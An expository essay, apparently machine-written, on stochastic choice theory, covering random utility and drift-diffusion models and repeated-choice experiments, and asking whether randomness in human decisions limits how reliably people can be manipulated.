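# Whether the randomness of human choice limits how reliably people can be manipulated

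## Choice probabilities and what a limit on influence means

People often answer the same question differently on different occasions. A diner may order soup on Monday and salad on Thursday from the same menu, and a survey respondent may agree with a statement in March and disagree with it in April. Psychologists have studied this inconsistency since the nineteenth century, and economists now study it as stochastic choice. In *Stochastic Choice Theory*, an introduction to the field, Strzalecki (2025) reports that people reverse a substantial share of their choices, whether the two trials are days or only minutes apart.

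If a person might answer either way, can anyone make the answer certain? Some argue that when chance enters into the choosing itself, even a perfectly designed influence only shifts the odds, and its success rate has a ceiling below 100%. Others reply that the apparent chance reflects factors that observers have failed to measure, or that people waver only when they barely care which option they get, so a strong enough push ends the wavering. A trained image classifier with fixed parameters gives the same picture the same label every time, so an attacker can reuse a picture that fools it. People may be less vulnerable to this kind of repeated attack, perhaps because they are inconsistent.

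### One person asked twice, many people asked once

A person's *choice probability* is the chance that they pick a given option when facing a particular choice on a particular occasion. *Within-person variability* means differences between one person's answers to the same question on different occasions. *Between-person variability* means stable differences between people in how they answer the same question.

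A single round of answers cannot show whether each person chooses partly at random or people simply have different fixed preferences. Suppose a thousand people choose between A and B, and 600 choose A. Everyone may have a 0.6 probability of choosing A, or 600 people may always choose A and 400 always choose B. Asking everyone a second time would distinguish the two cases. If everyone has a choice probability of 0.6, a person's two answers match when both are A (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) or both are B (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), so they match 52% of the time. If preferences are fixed, they match 100% of the time. To get all thousand people to choose A, someone would have to raise every person's probability of choosing A to 1 in the first case, and change the preferences of 400 people in the second.

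The theory has the same ambiguity as the data. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of the economics of choices between separate options, pointed out that one subject who draws new tastes on each occasion is formally equivalent to an experimenter drawing people at random, each with fixed tastes, and asking each of them once. Economists like this result because it lets them treat noisy data as the choices of consistent consumers, but it complicates the question of manipulation. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) explains that in the study of demand, the probability that option *i* beats option *j* is the share of a population that prefers *i*, whereas psychologists use the same symbol for one individual's chance of choosing *i*. Only the psychologists' meaning concerns a limit on influencing a person.

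In *A Measure of Behavioral Heterogeneity*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2022) describe three populations in which 5/8 of all choices go to the same one of two options. In the first, everyone picks that option with probability 5/8. In the second, 5/8 of the people always pick it and 3/8 always pick the other. In the third, a third of the people pick it with probability 3/8 and two thirds with probability 3/4. In all three populations, two people drawn at random make different choices with probability 15/32. But if the same person chooses twice, on these numbers the two choices match about 53% of the time in the first population, 100% in the second and 59% in the third.

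So separating the two kinds of variability requires repeated choices. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) makes a similar argument for a broader class of models, that data from several occasions make it easier to recover the types of people behind aggregate choices. But *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on testing models of random choice, warns that subjects' repeated answers may be correlated, and that experiments often contain too few repetitions to estimate any individual's probabilities. A person who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it just to seem consistent, and will then look steadier than they are.

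### The random utility model

The standard formal account of a wavering choice goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which starts from the observation that the same person judges the same pair of things differently on successive occasions. When someone compares two handwriting samples, for example, the impression of excellence that each one makes fluctuates around a most common value, and the person picks whichever sample seems better at that moment. The judgments nearly always go one way if the two most common values are far apart compared with the fluctuations, but vary from one occasion to the next if the values are close together. Thurstone meant the law for one observer who compares a pair many times. Extending it to a group whose members each judge once requires an extra assumption, which Thurstone considered safe if the group is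 not "split in some curious way with prejudices." The group of 600 people who always choose A and 400 who always choose B is split in this way.

Economists call the general version a *random utility model*: a person picks the option whose value plus a random term is highest. With two options, write *v*(A) and *v*(B) for the values and e(A) and e(B) for the random terms. The person picks A when

*v*(A) + e(A) > *v*(B) + e(B),

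or, after moving terms across, when *v*(A) − *v*(B) is larger than e(B) − e(A). The left side of that comparison is the *value gap*, how much more the person values A than B. The right side is noise, whatever its source, and its typical size is the *noise scale*. If the noise follows a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, the choice probability comes out as the logit formula:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/scale))

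Here P(A) is the probability of choosing A, exp is the exponential function, gap is the value gap, and scale is the noise scale, measured in the same units as the gap. P(A) is 0.5 when the gap is zero, 0.73 when the gap equals the noise scale, 0.95 when it is three times the scale, and 0.993 when it is five times the scale. A negative gap means the person prefers B.

The logit formula can also be derived from an axiom about observable choices, proposed by the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959, that assumes no hidden fluctuations. The axiom states that the odds between two options stay the same when other options become available. It follows that each option has a positive weight and that people choose it with probability equal to its share of the total weight, so for a pair P(A) = *w*(A) / (*w*(A) + *w*(B)). Setting *w* = exp(*v*/scale) gives the logit formula. Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship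 between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, reports that for choices between pairs, Luce's axiom is equivalent to Thurstone's model with a logistic curve in place of the normal one, and that the logistic and normal versions give almost identical numerical predictions.

Taken literally, the formula implies that randomness always limits manipulation, because no finite gap makes P(A) equal to 1. Yellott adopts the convention that choice probabilities are never zero or one, since all the Thurstone-type models under study imply it. But this is a property of the curve that theorists chose, and it is little evidence about people. A gap of fourteen noise scales gives a probability above 0.999999, which leaves a chance of failure too small to matter to a manipulator. Whether influence can create gaps that large in a real person is an empirical question.

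Choices also reveal only the ratio of the gap to the scale. Doubling both leaves P(A) unchanged, so choices between one pair of options cannot distinguish strong but erratic preferences from mild and steady ones.

### What an influence can change

In these terms an influence can act on the value gap, on the noise scale, or on the set of options.

The most obvious way to influence a choice is to change the gap, as a discount, an argument or a threat does by making one option worth more to the person relative to the other. Widening the gap by one noise scale multiplies the odds of choosing A by about 2.7. To raise the probability of choosing A from 0.6 to 0.99, an influence must widen the gap from 0.4 noise scales to 4.6, more than an elevenfold increase. Gaps can also shrink. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) gave people pairs of lotteries with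 the option of letting a coin toss decide, then offered the same pairs with every payoff halved. Halving the payoffs narrows the gap between the lotteries, and participants chose the coin toss more often.

The noise scale is a less familiar target for manipulation. Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Measuring Choice Difficulty* that describing a payoff as the sum of many positive and negative numbers, instead of as a single amount, would likely make choices noisier even though the payoff is the same. If someone picks B over A nine times in ten, doubling the noise scale raises the probability of A in the formula from 0.1 to 0.25. Adding more noise moves that probability closer to 0.5 but never above it, so a manipulator can use confusion to get a usually rejected option chosen more often, but not to make it the more likely choice. Lowering the noise helps only the option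 the person already favours. Halving the scale, for example, raises a probability of 0.6 to 0.69. Less random choices aren't necessarily better understood, because Chambers and colleagues prove that the randomness of a choice, the chooser's confidence in it and the chooser's understanding of the problem are in general unrelated.

The effect of a small added value on a choice also depends on which options are being compared. In a classic example, which He and Natenzon attribute to the statistician L. J. Savage, a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. A shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child still hesitates between the pony and the bicycle with the bell, but immediately chooses that bicycle over the one without. The bell adds the same small value in both comparisons, but it hardly affects the first and decides the second. A model with a single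 fixed noise scale has trouble explaining this, and He and Natenzon study models in which the scale grows with how different the options are. They cite an experiment in which prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles was larger. For the same difference in area, the inmates were right 85% of the time when the shapes were similar and 67% when they were not. Under the logit formula, those figures imply a noise scale about two and a half times as large for the dissimilar pair.

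Adding an option can also change choice probabilities. McFadden imagines people evenly divided between a pony and a bicycle, then adds a second bicycle that differs only in colour. Half still choose the pony, and the other half split between the bicycles, so the first bicycle's share drops from one half to a quarter. Under Luce's axiom, a third would choose each option. The alternatives a manipulator offers can therefore matter as much as anything said about the target option.

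### Forecasting a choice and controlling it

The *prediction limit* is the best accuracy any forecaster could reach on a person's choices, given how variable those choices are. The *control limit* is the highest probability of choosing a target option that any allowed influence could produce. The argument that nobody can control what nobody can predict confuses these two limits.

A choice can be hard to predict but easy to influence. Left alone with the pony and the bicycle, the child in the shop is equally likely to choose either, so even the best forecaster is right only half the time. But if a parent who wants to go home with the bicycle that has a bell takes the pony away and offers the two bicycles, the child will almost certainly choose the one with the bell. Conversely, anyone can predict that a lifelong vegetarian will turn down the steak, but that doesn't give them the power to change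 the answer.

The control limit depends on what the influencer is allowed to do. If the parent can add bells but cannot remove the pony, the limit is barely above one half. A claim that human choice caps influence therefore means little unless someone specifies the means, such as words alone, money, control over the menu, or force.

The limit on prediction similarly depends on what the forecaster knows. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) defines *irreducible error* as the error that remains when a forecaster makes the best possible use of a given set of measured features. It differs between problems, so in the paper's example 55% accuracy is striking for the direction of a stock price but dismal for the movement of the Earth. Measuring more features can reduce it. Among the 600 people who always choose A and the 400 who always choose B, a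 forecaster who knows nothing about individuals is right 60% of the time, while one who asked everybody yesterday is right every time. If everyone instead chooses A with probability 0.6, yesterday's answers don't help, and both forecasters are right 60% of the time.

That last case also shows that predictions can be right more often than people agree with themselves. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 1,052 American adults answered a long survey twice, two weeks apart. Participants repeated 79.5% of their answers. The best simulations of individual participants, which language models produced from interviews and other survey responses, matched 72.8% of the answers, or 75.2% after the researchers trained a model on other participants' answers to the same questions. Simulations could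 match more than 79.5%, because people who choose A with probability 0.6 agree with themselves 52% of the time, while a forecaster who always predicts A is right 60% of the time.

The true limit on prediction could be higher than the 79.5% self-agreement rate. Suppose, for simplicity, that every question had two options and that people's two answers were independent draws from unchanged probabilities. (The real items had more options on average, since random guessing scored 35%.) If everyone picked their favoured option 88.4% of the time, their two answers would match 79.5% of the time, and a forecaster who knew the favourites would be right 88.4% of the time. The self-agreement rate would be the same if 59% of people always gave the same answer and 41% chose at random each time, but the best forecaster would then be right only 79.5% of the time. Under these assumptions, the prediction limit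 is at least as high as the self-agreement rate.

The two limits also interact, because a forecaster with influence can change the outcome it forecasts. Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction, as when a platform's guess about what a user will watch decides what the platform shows. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, which means fitting the existing pattern, from steering, which means changing it. A forecaster can do well by either. *Performative Power* (2022) shows formally that a firm that chooses its predictor by the loss it will suffer after people react can never do worse than a firm that treats people's behaviour as given, because it can also push them towards more predictable behaviour. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster understood anyone. Accuracy on average is weak evidence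 too. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes cases in which forecasts match the frequencies of outcomes perfectly but explain none of the variation between them. Similarly, forecasting "60% for A" for everyone would be correct in both of the thousand-person populations but would not show who chooses what.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

A con artist who needs one signature this afternoon cares about the choice probability itself, the chance that this person signs on this occasion. People who ask whether human randomness limits manipulation usually have this kind of case in mind.

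A sender of fraudulent emails has an easier task, because one click is enough and the sender can keep trying. If a recipient has an independent 5% chance of clicking on each email, the probability of at least one click in sixty emails is about 95%.

An election campaign tries to influence many people at once. If a million voters each independently choose a candidate with probability 0.6, the candidate's share will fall within about a tenth of a percentage point of 60% nineteen times in twenty. The campaign can therefore rely on the total, even though each voter's choice is as uncertain as before. It still cannot rely on more than 60%, because averaging reduces the random variation around the choice probability without changing the probability itself. A ceiling of, say, 90% on the probability of getting one person to make a particular choice on one occasion would matter a great deal to a con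 artist with a single target, but hardly at all to someone emailing many people.

### The machine in the comparison

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam. Developers train it by adjusting a large set of numbers, its weights, until its labels match known examples. A *fixed-weight classifier* is one whose weights no longer change, so it applies the same computation to every input. An *adversarial example* is an input to which someone has made small, deliberate changes so that the model misclassifies it, such as a photograph with pixel changes too faint for a person to notice. Many classifiers pass the gap between two scores through the same logistic curve as the logit formula, but they normally report the higher-scoring category instead of drawing one at random. Leaving aside small variations in hardware and software, the choice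 probability for any given input is therefore 0 or 1, and an attacker who has moved it from 0 to 1 can expect the same input to work again.

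## The view that noise in the person limits every influence

On one view, the brain processes the same question slightly differently each time, so no influence works on a person as consistently as a doctored picture works on a fixed-weight classifier. An offer or a lie that succeeded on Monday may fail on Tuesday, even if nothing relevant has happened in between. If this is right, the control limit is below 1 for every choice.

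Support for this view comes from experiments in which people answer the same question more than once, and from theories of how the brain turns uncertain information into a decision.

### Gambles offered again and again

Economic theory in the 1940s treated a person's preferences between gambles as fixed. At Harvard in 1949, the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychology student Philip Nogee tried to measure those preferences. They needed to find bets that a person was indifferent about, but it wasn't clear how indifference would show in the person's choices. According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, they borrowed Thurstone's idea of fluctuating judgments, offered each bet many times, and counted a person as indifferent to it if they accepted half the time. Their subjects, ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen, accepted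 or refused dice bets for small amounts of real money. One undergraduate chose so erratically that Mosteller and Nogee couldn't fit a curve to the choices.

Economists still reproduce Mosteller and Nogee's record of another subject, who could win a prize with probability 2/3 or lose five cents with probability 1/3. He faced seven versions of this bet fourteen times each (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2014). According to *Beyond choice* (Butler, Isoni and colleagues, 2013), he never accepted when the prize was 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. For prizes between 9 and 12 cents, he sometimes accepted and sometimes refused the same bet, and he accepted more often as the prize rose. Mosteller and Nogee estimated that he would accept half the time at 10.6 cents. Someone with fixed preferences would have refused every bet below some prize and accepted every bet above it.

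Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, collected more repetitions from each person. The five gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Tversky tried them on 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who tended to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were similar but the better odds when they were far apart. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose twenty times between the gambles in each of the ten pairs. Tversky mixed in other gambles so that the students wouldn't remember their earlier answers, and afterwards they weren't sure whether any pair had come up more than once.

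In 78 of the 80 combinations of student and pair, the student chose each gamble at least once. Tversky's reported proportions imply that two answers picked at random from the same student on the same pair would differ about 41% of the time. Tversky saw no sign that learning or changing tastes explained this kind of inconsistency, and attributed it to "inherent variability or momentary fluctuation in the evaluative process."

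That 41% is high partly because Tversky made the gambles nearly equal in value, with average payoffs from $1.46 to $1.83. The students' answers were noisy, but they also followed a rule. One student chose each gamble over the next one in the series 75% to 85% of the time, yet chose the first over the last only 15% of the time. Somebody who knew that student's rule could have strongly influenced the choice, though not guaranteed it, just by deciding which pair to offer.

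Later experimenters generally used more questions and fewer repetitions. Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, had people answer 100 pairwise questions on two separate occasions to compare theories of how people value gambles. Butler and colleagues point out that Orme and Hey fitted those theories assuming the noise was equally large for every pair. In the random utility model, this means the value gap can differ between questions while the noise scale stays fixed.

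*Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) analyses choices between 91 pairs of lotteries that subjects saw twice, and reports that the average subject switched on slightly more than 29% of them, a typical rate for this kind of experiment. If everyone picked their favourite lottery with the same probability every time, that rate would put the probability at about 0.82. Yet the lottery that most people chose changed in only 4 of the 91 pairs, and in those four the expected values were close. The group's choices were far steadier than those of its members, as expected when many people's choices are combined, but anyone trying to influence one particular member would have had to deal with that person's own reversals, which averaged 29% across subjects.

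The reversals may not all be errors. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) lists a preference for randomization as one reason a person might choose differently in the same situation. Agranov and Ortoleva have studied this possibility directly.

### Keeping the context the same

One objection is that the same question was repeated in a different setting. Experimenters often shuffle the order of their questions, so a gamble may follow a generous one the first time and a stingy one the second. A prize of £50 looks large after a run of prizes between £10 and £20, and small after a run above £100. If this causes the reversals, the noise comes from the experiment rather than the person, and a manipulator who controls the setting could remove it.

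Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) tested this in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*. They had 166 participants at the University of Warwick go through 50 pairs of gambles four times, choosing one gamble from each pair. The pairs came in one order in the first and third rounds and another in the second and fourth. In three pairs one gamble was clearly better, and the researchers used these to remove eleven people who seemed to be choosing at random. They showed the probabilities as written fractions, because people might read a picture of a probability differently each time. They also withheld the results of the gambles until the end, so that a lucky win couldn't affect the next choice.

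Participants made the same choice in 80.7% of all comparisons between two rounds, and matching the order made no detectable difference. If changing context had caused the inconsistency, people should have agreed with themselves more often when the order was the same.

Spicer and colleagues point out a weakness in this design. Rounds with the same order were always two rounds apart, and people agree with themselves less as the gap between rounds grows, so the extra distance might have hidden a benefit from matching. They therefore ran another experiment in which 29 people each answered 75 different questions twelve times, over three days within a week. They varied which rounds shared an order, so that matching rounds were sometimes next to each other. Participants agreed with themselves 76.0% of the time, and the order again had no effect. By the researchers' calculation, the data were about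 200 times as likely if order had no effect as if it had one. After accounting for the number of rounds in between, people were also no less consistent between days than within a day. That counts against explanations based on things that change from day to day, such as sleep or mood.

The experiments rule out one external cause fairly convincingly, but not all of them. Spicer and colleagues say that controlling every outside source of noise is probably impossible, and participants' attention still wandered in ways that nobody recorded.

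Two other results fit poorly with the idea that each person carries a fixed amount of noise. Participants became more consistent with practice, and they were less consistent across rounds that were further apart. Spicer and colleagues conclude that models should not just add an independent random error to every decision. The growing consistency didn't come from better choices, since participants in the larger experiment chose the gamble with the higher average payoff less often as they went on, and drifted towards whichever gamble was less likely to give the worst result. An experienced target may therefore be more consistent than a new one, and recent information about a target is more useful to a manipulator than old information.

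### Experts, moral choices and logic problems

Trained professionals also contradict themselves about their own work, so people's inconsistency in bets for pocket money may not be due only to a lack of effort. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this within-person variability *occasion noise*.

Fingerprint examiners are a good test of human consistency, because courts rely on them and the prints they compare don't change. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that each of them had already compared about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger and 90.1% of their decisions that they did not. When they changed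 a decision, it was mostly to "inconclusive" and seldom to the opposite answer. They were less consistent on the comparisons they rated difficult.

Examiners in that study had wrongly matched two prints in four of the retested cases, and none of them made the same mistake again. They repeated 30% of their wrong exclusions. Unlike an image that fools a fixed-weight classifier, a pair of prints that had fooled an examiner usually did not fool the same examiner twice. However, four cases are very few, and nobody had designed those prints to deceive. We should expect accidental errors to disappear on a second look, but a deliberately built illusion might not.

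Estimates of quantities vary much more. Over three months, Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007), in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-Based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, asked seven experienced software professionals to estimate how much work sixty programming tasks would take. Six of the tasks came up twice without the professionals knowing it, and the two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average.

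Moral judgments are a harder case for the noise view, since people might be expected to hold firm on questions of life and death. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a single available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each person completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons, and six of the comparisons came back twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions each time so that people would not recognise the repeats. They analysed the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, of whom 132 completed all five.

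Participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. The 20% figure is closer to the gambling results than it looks, because someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will answer differently 32% of the time when asked the same question twice. Participants were most consistent when seven of the features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were more evenly split.

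Keswani and colleagues deny that these reversals are just random noise, because people changed their answers more often on scenarios that were difficult for them, when they weighed more features, and when they took longer to decide. But the noise view also predicts the link with difficulty, which weakens their objection. In the random utility model, a chooser reverses most often when the value gap is small. Knowing which scenarios someone will waver on doesn't tell anyone which option they will choose on a given occasion.

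Their better evidence is that some participants changed their method. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the models disagreed more when the sessions were further apart. About 150 people were below the median for the stability of both their answers and their models. The steadier participants tended to rely more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. A change of mind isn't noise, and an influencer who notices it can adapt. Only the remaining variation around a person's current view could limit influence, and the study's reversal rates don't separate that variation from changes of mind.

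Keswani and colleagues also trained a neural network on each person's own choices. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Within-person variability lowers the accuracy that this kind of forecaster reaches in practice.

Logic problems leave less room for changing one's values, since the right answer stays the same. Bombach, Lakshmanan and Ragni (2026), in *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning*, reanalysed an experiment in which 100 people solved all 64 classical syllogisms twice, a week apart, without feedback. A syllogism gives two premises, such as "All architects are bakers" and "All chemists are bakers", and asks what follows (in this case, nothing about architects and chemists). The researchers encoded each answer as a short string of binary features and measured how much two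 complete sets of answers differed.

Bombach and colleagues emphasise stability, because people's second set of answers was closer to their own first set than to anybody else's. The difference was small enough to support the noise view at least as well. The average distance between first and second answers was about 9 on their scale for the same person and about 11.5 for two different people, so after a week people's answers were only about a fifth closer to their own earlier answers than to someone else's. Some of the change was learning, since scores often improved on the second attempt. But people also got some problems wrong that they had first got right, and this was more likely when the correct answer had been out of line with their answers to similar problems, which suggests that isolated correct answers were partly luck.

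### How a noisy brain would make a choice

These results show that people's choices vary, but they don't explain why. In *Taking Probabilistic Choice Seriously*, Konovalova and Pachur sort the possible sources into variability in the person's own processing, uncertainty in the environment, and slips in carrying out a choice, such as pressing the wrong key out of boredom or haste. Within the person's processing, they separate noise in perception from noise in computation. Memory is one plausible source of noise in computation. If people value an option by recalling a few past experiences with it, and recall different ones each time, their valuation will change even though their memories haven't.

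The best-known mathematical account of such a process is the *drift-diffusion model*, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed in *A Theory of Memory Retrieval* (1978) to explain how quickly and accurately people recognise items they have studied. It works like this:

1. The person starts with a running tally of evidence at zero, halfway between an upper bound for option A and a lower bound for option B.
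2. At each moment, a small piece of evidence arrives. On average it points towards the better option, and the average push per unit of time is the *drift rate*. Each piece also contains random error, so some of them point the wrong way.
3. The person adds each piece to the tally, which wanders up and down but tends to move in the direction of the drift.
4. As soon as the tally reaches a bound, the person stops and chooses the corresponding option. The time this takes is the decision time.

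Two people with the same preferences can therefore choose differently, and so can one person on two occasions, because an unlucky run of errors can carry the tally to the wrong bound. If the drift rate is constant, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × drift × bound / noise²))

where bound is the distance from the starting point to either bound, and noise² is the variance that random error adds to the tally per unit of time. This is the logit formula again, with the drift rate as the value gap and noise²/(2 × bound) as the noise scale. The model adds an explanation of where the noise scale comes from: it depends on how much error there is in the evidence and on how much evidence the person insists on before deciding.

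For example, with a noise of 1, a bound of 1 and a drift rate of 0.5, a person chooses A 73% of the time. If they become more cautious and double the bound, they choose A 88% of the time but take over three times as long on average. If the bound stays at 1 and someone instead makes A much more attractive, raising the drift rate to 2, the person chooses A 98% of the time and takes about half as long as at first.

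As with the value gap in the logit formula, a high enough drift rate brings P(A) arbitrarily close to 1. But Ratcliff's version also lets the drift rate vary from one trial to the next. Noise within a decision averages out if the person keeps collecting evidence, but a drift rate that favours the other option on a given occasion does so throughout that decision. If the average drift favours A by one standard deviation of this variation between occasions, even unlimited deliberation raises P(A) to only 84%. At two standard deviations the figure is 97.7%. Telling someone to take their time would therefore not make them reliable, but widening the value gap still would.

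#### Replaying the same stimulus

Psychologists use the *double-pass method* to measure how much noise comes from inside the person. David Green applied it to hearing in the 1960s, and other researchers later used it to study vision. An experimenter creates stimuli with random noise, such as grainy images that may contain a faint target. Observers judge the whole series, then judge the same series again without being told it is a repeat. Because the stimuli are identical both times, any change in an observer's answer must come from something other than the stimulus.

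The rate of agreement shows how large the internal noise is compared with the noise in the images. If the images contain no real signal, the observer has no bias towards either answer, and both kinds of noise are normally distributed, observers would agree with themselves between half the time, when their answers have nothing to do with the images, and every time, when they have no internal noise. If the two kinds of noise are equally strong, the rate is two thirds.

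By the same logic, a person who always makes the same mistake on the same image has a faulty rule, and somebody who learned the rule could exploit it repeatedly, much as an attacker exploits a classifier. This would not work on a person whose mistakes change each time they see the image.

Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, asked where in the decision process noise arises. Participants saw a series of ambiguous visual cues and judged which of two categories the series came from. They had to perceive each cue, combine it with the earlier ones, and then select a response. The length of the series helps to tell these stages apart, because noise in selecting a response enters once per decision, while noise in combining the cues enters with every cue and builds up. The researchers concluded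 that most of the participants' departures from ideal performance came from the combining stage, which they call inference. They attributed about two thirds of the departures from this stage to random imprecision and the rest to systematic bias.

This finding supports the noise view. A manipulator could get around sensory noise by printing the message in larger type, or response noise by adding a confirmation button. Imprecise inference is much harder to get around, since an argument or an offer only works if the target reasons about it. Drugowitsch and colleagues conclude that their results put an upper bound on how predictable human choices can be in uncertain environments.

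But an upper bound on prediction is not an upper bound on control, and their participants were judging cues that the experimenters had deliberately made ambiguous. Any replay can also show only that the variation wasn't in the stimulus, which is all "internal" means here. Internal noise therefore includes the observer's attention, tiredness and memory of the previous image, even if each of them has causes that somebody could in principle measure.

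### What follows for manipulation

Someone who accepts all this can argue that every influence, whether a bribe, a threat, a true argument or a false one, has to pass through the target's perception, memory and reasoning before it affects the choice. Those processes add their own noise each time. A manipulator can choose the influence but not the errors in processing it, and even perfect knowledge of the target doesn't help, because those errors don't exist yet when the manipulator acts. On this view, the probability that the target chooses the option the manipulator wants stays below 1, whatever the means.

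There is also reason to expect people to keep some of this noise. Konovalova and Pachur review evidence that variable behaviour benefits the creature that shows it. Animals that sometimes switch feeding places cope better when conditions change, prey that flee erratically are harder to catch, and unpredictable play is often the best strategy in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. If being predictable makes a creature easy to exploit, some unpredictability protects it. This evidence is suggestive at most, since erratic flight and bluffing are responses to an opponent, and most people being manipulated don't know they have one.

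As with the logit formula, though, a probability below 1 may still be so close to 1 that a manipulator wouldn't notice the difference. How close it can get depends on the kind of noise.

If a person's errors in weighing evidence are independent, they mostly cancel. Suppose each argument for signing a contract pushes the target towards signing by half as much as the typical error in weighing it. A target who starts out indifferent signs 69% of the time after one argument and about 98% of the time after sixteen. On this model, noise in inference means the manipulator needs more arguments, but it doesn't limit how reliable manipulation can become. Errors that the arguments share, such as distrust of the salesman that day, don't cancel.

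Noise would cap an influence's reliability if it grew in proportion to the influence. Konovalova and Pachur describe work by Pirrone and colleagues, who suggest that larger rewards make the accumulation of evidence noisier. In the extreme case, doubling a bribe doubles both the value gap and the noise scale. If the gap is always twice the noise scale, the target takes the bribe 88% of the time, however large the bribe. The gambling experiments don't fit this extreme, since participants in the larger of Spicer and colleagues' experiments repeated their own choices more often when the gambles' average payoffs were further apart. Noise might still grow more slowly than the gap, in which case each extra pound would have less effect than the last, but there would be no ceiling.

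There would also be a cap if people sometimes chose without regard to the options. If the share of such choices, called the lapse rate, were 4%, and lapses split evenly between two options, no influence on the value gap could raise the probability of choosing either one above 98%.

The strength of the noise view therefore depends on how people behave under strong pressure, which the studies of repeated choice did not test, since nobody in them was trying to get participants to pick a particular option. The researchers also had good reasons to use questions on which people might waver, because they learn little about preferences from a question that everyone answers the same way every time. Tversky built the gambles to be nearly equal in value, and Spicer and colleagues left pairs with an obviously better gamble out of their consistency figures. Reversal rates of 20% to 40% thus describe choices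 in which the gap between the options was small compared with the noise. They imply a limit on every influence only if the noise grows along with the gap when somebody widens it on purpose.

The oldest of the experiments comes closest to testing that assumption, because Mosteller and Nogee did change the incentive. Their subject, whose choices were otherwise noisy, refused the bet all fourteen times when the prize was 7 cents and accepted it all fourteen times when the prize was 16 cents. But fourteen acceptances out of fourteen don't show that he was certain to accept. Someone with a 0.9 probability of accepting would produce such a run nearly a quarter of the time, and the result rules out only probabilities below about 0.81 at the usual 95% level of confidence. Showing in the same way that a probability was above 0.99 would take about 300 acceptances in a row from one person. Tversky,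 who repeated each question more often than any of the other researchers who studied gambles here, stopped at twenty.

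## The view that the randomness is only unmeasured causes

Someone eats at the same restaurant most Fridays but goes to the one across the road whenever an ex-partner is walking into the usual place. A researcher who records only which restaurant the diner chose will put the exceptions down to chance. Wang and Wilson (2026) use a similar example in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* to explain how a deterministic process can look random when a model leaves out one of its causes.

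Every reversal in the studies of repeated choice could have an unmeasured cause. Mosteller and Nogee's subject, who sometimes accepted a bet and sometimes refused the same one, may have had a reason each time that nobody recorded. If so, a choice probability of 0.6 describes how much an observer knows, and a better-informed observer would assign the same choice a different probability. The control limit would then depend on the influencer's information and could rise with each cause the influencer learned to measure.

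### What the random term stands for

The random utility model does not specify what its random term represents. When Jacob Marschak and H. D. Block formulated the model in 1960, they had in mind one person who faces the same options repeatedly and whose preferences vary between occasions. According to Batley's *On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility* (2007), McFadden turned it into a model of a population. The motive was practical, since economists were more interested in markets than in individuals and had data suited to studying markets.

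The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), contrasts two interpretations of randomness in choice. Thurstone and Luce treated an individual's choice as intrinsically probabilistic, while McFadden treated it as deterministic and attributed the uncertainty to the analyst's imperfect information about the options and the people. In Access Magazine, McFadden explains that the cost and other attributes of the options set a tipping point in the distribution of tastes, and people on opposite sides of it make different choices.

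The pony and the bicycle can be read this way. McFadden splits the random part of the model into the weights that people give to attributes, which differ across the population, and a remainder specific to each option. The choice between a pony and a bicycle depends on whether a child prefers animals or machines, so an analyst who knew which children love animals would remove most of the apparent randomness. When two bicycles differ only in colour, tastes largely cancel out and the choice depends on the remainder.

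Charles Manski, another economist, models a commuter in *More on random utility models with bounded ambiguity* (2017). The commuter chooses between two ways of getting to work by adding up the travel time they expect, attributes the researcher can see (such as cost), and a term ε for everything else, which might include having a heavy bag that day. The commuter knows ε when deciding, but the researcher knows neither ε nor the expected travel time. Manski proves that if the researcher can't tell, for almost anyone, which way of travelling the person expects to be faster, choices alone don't narrow down the estimates of preferences at all. Manski prefers to solve this by asking people what they expect.

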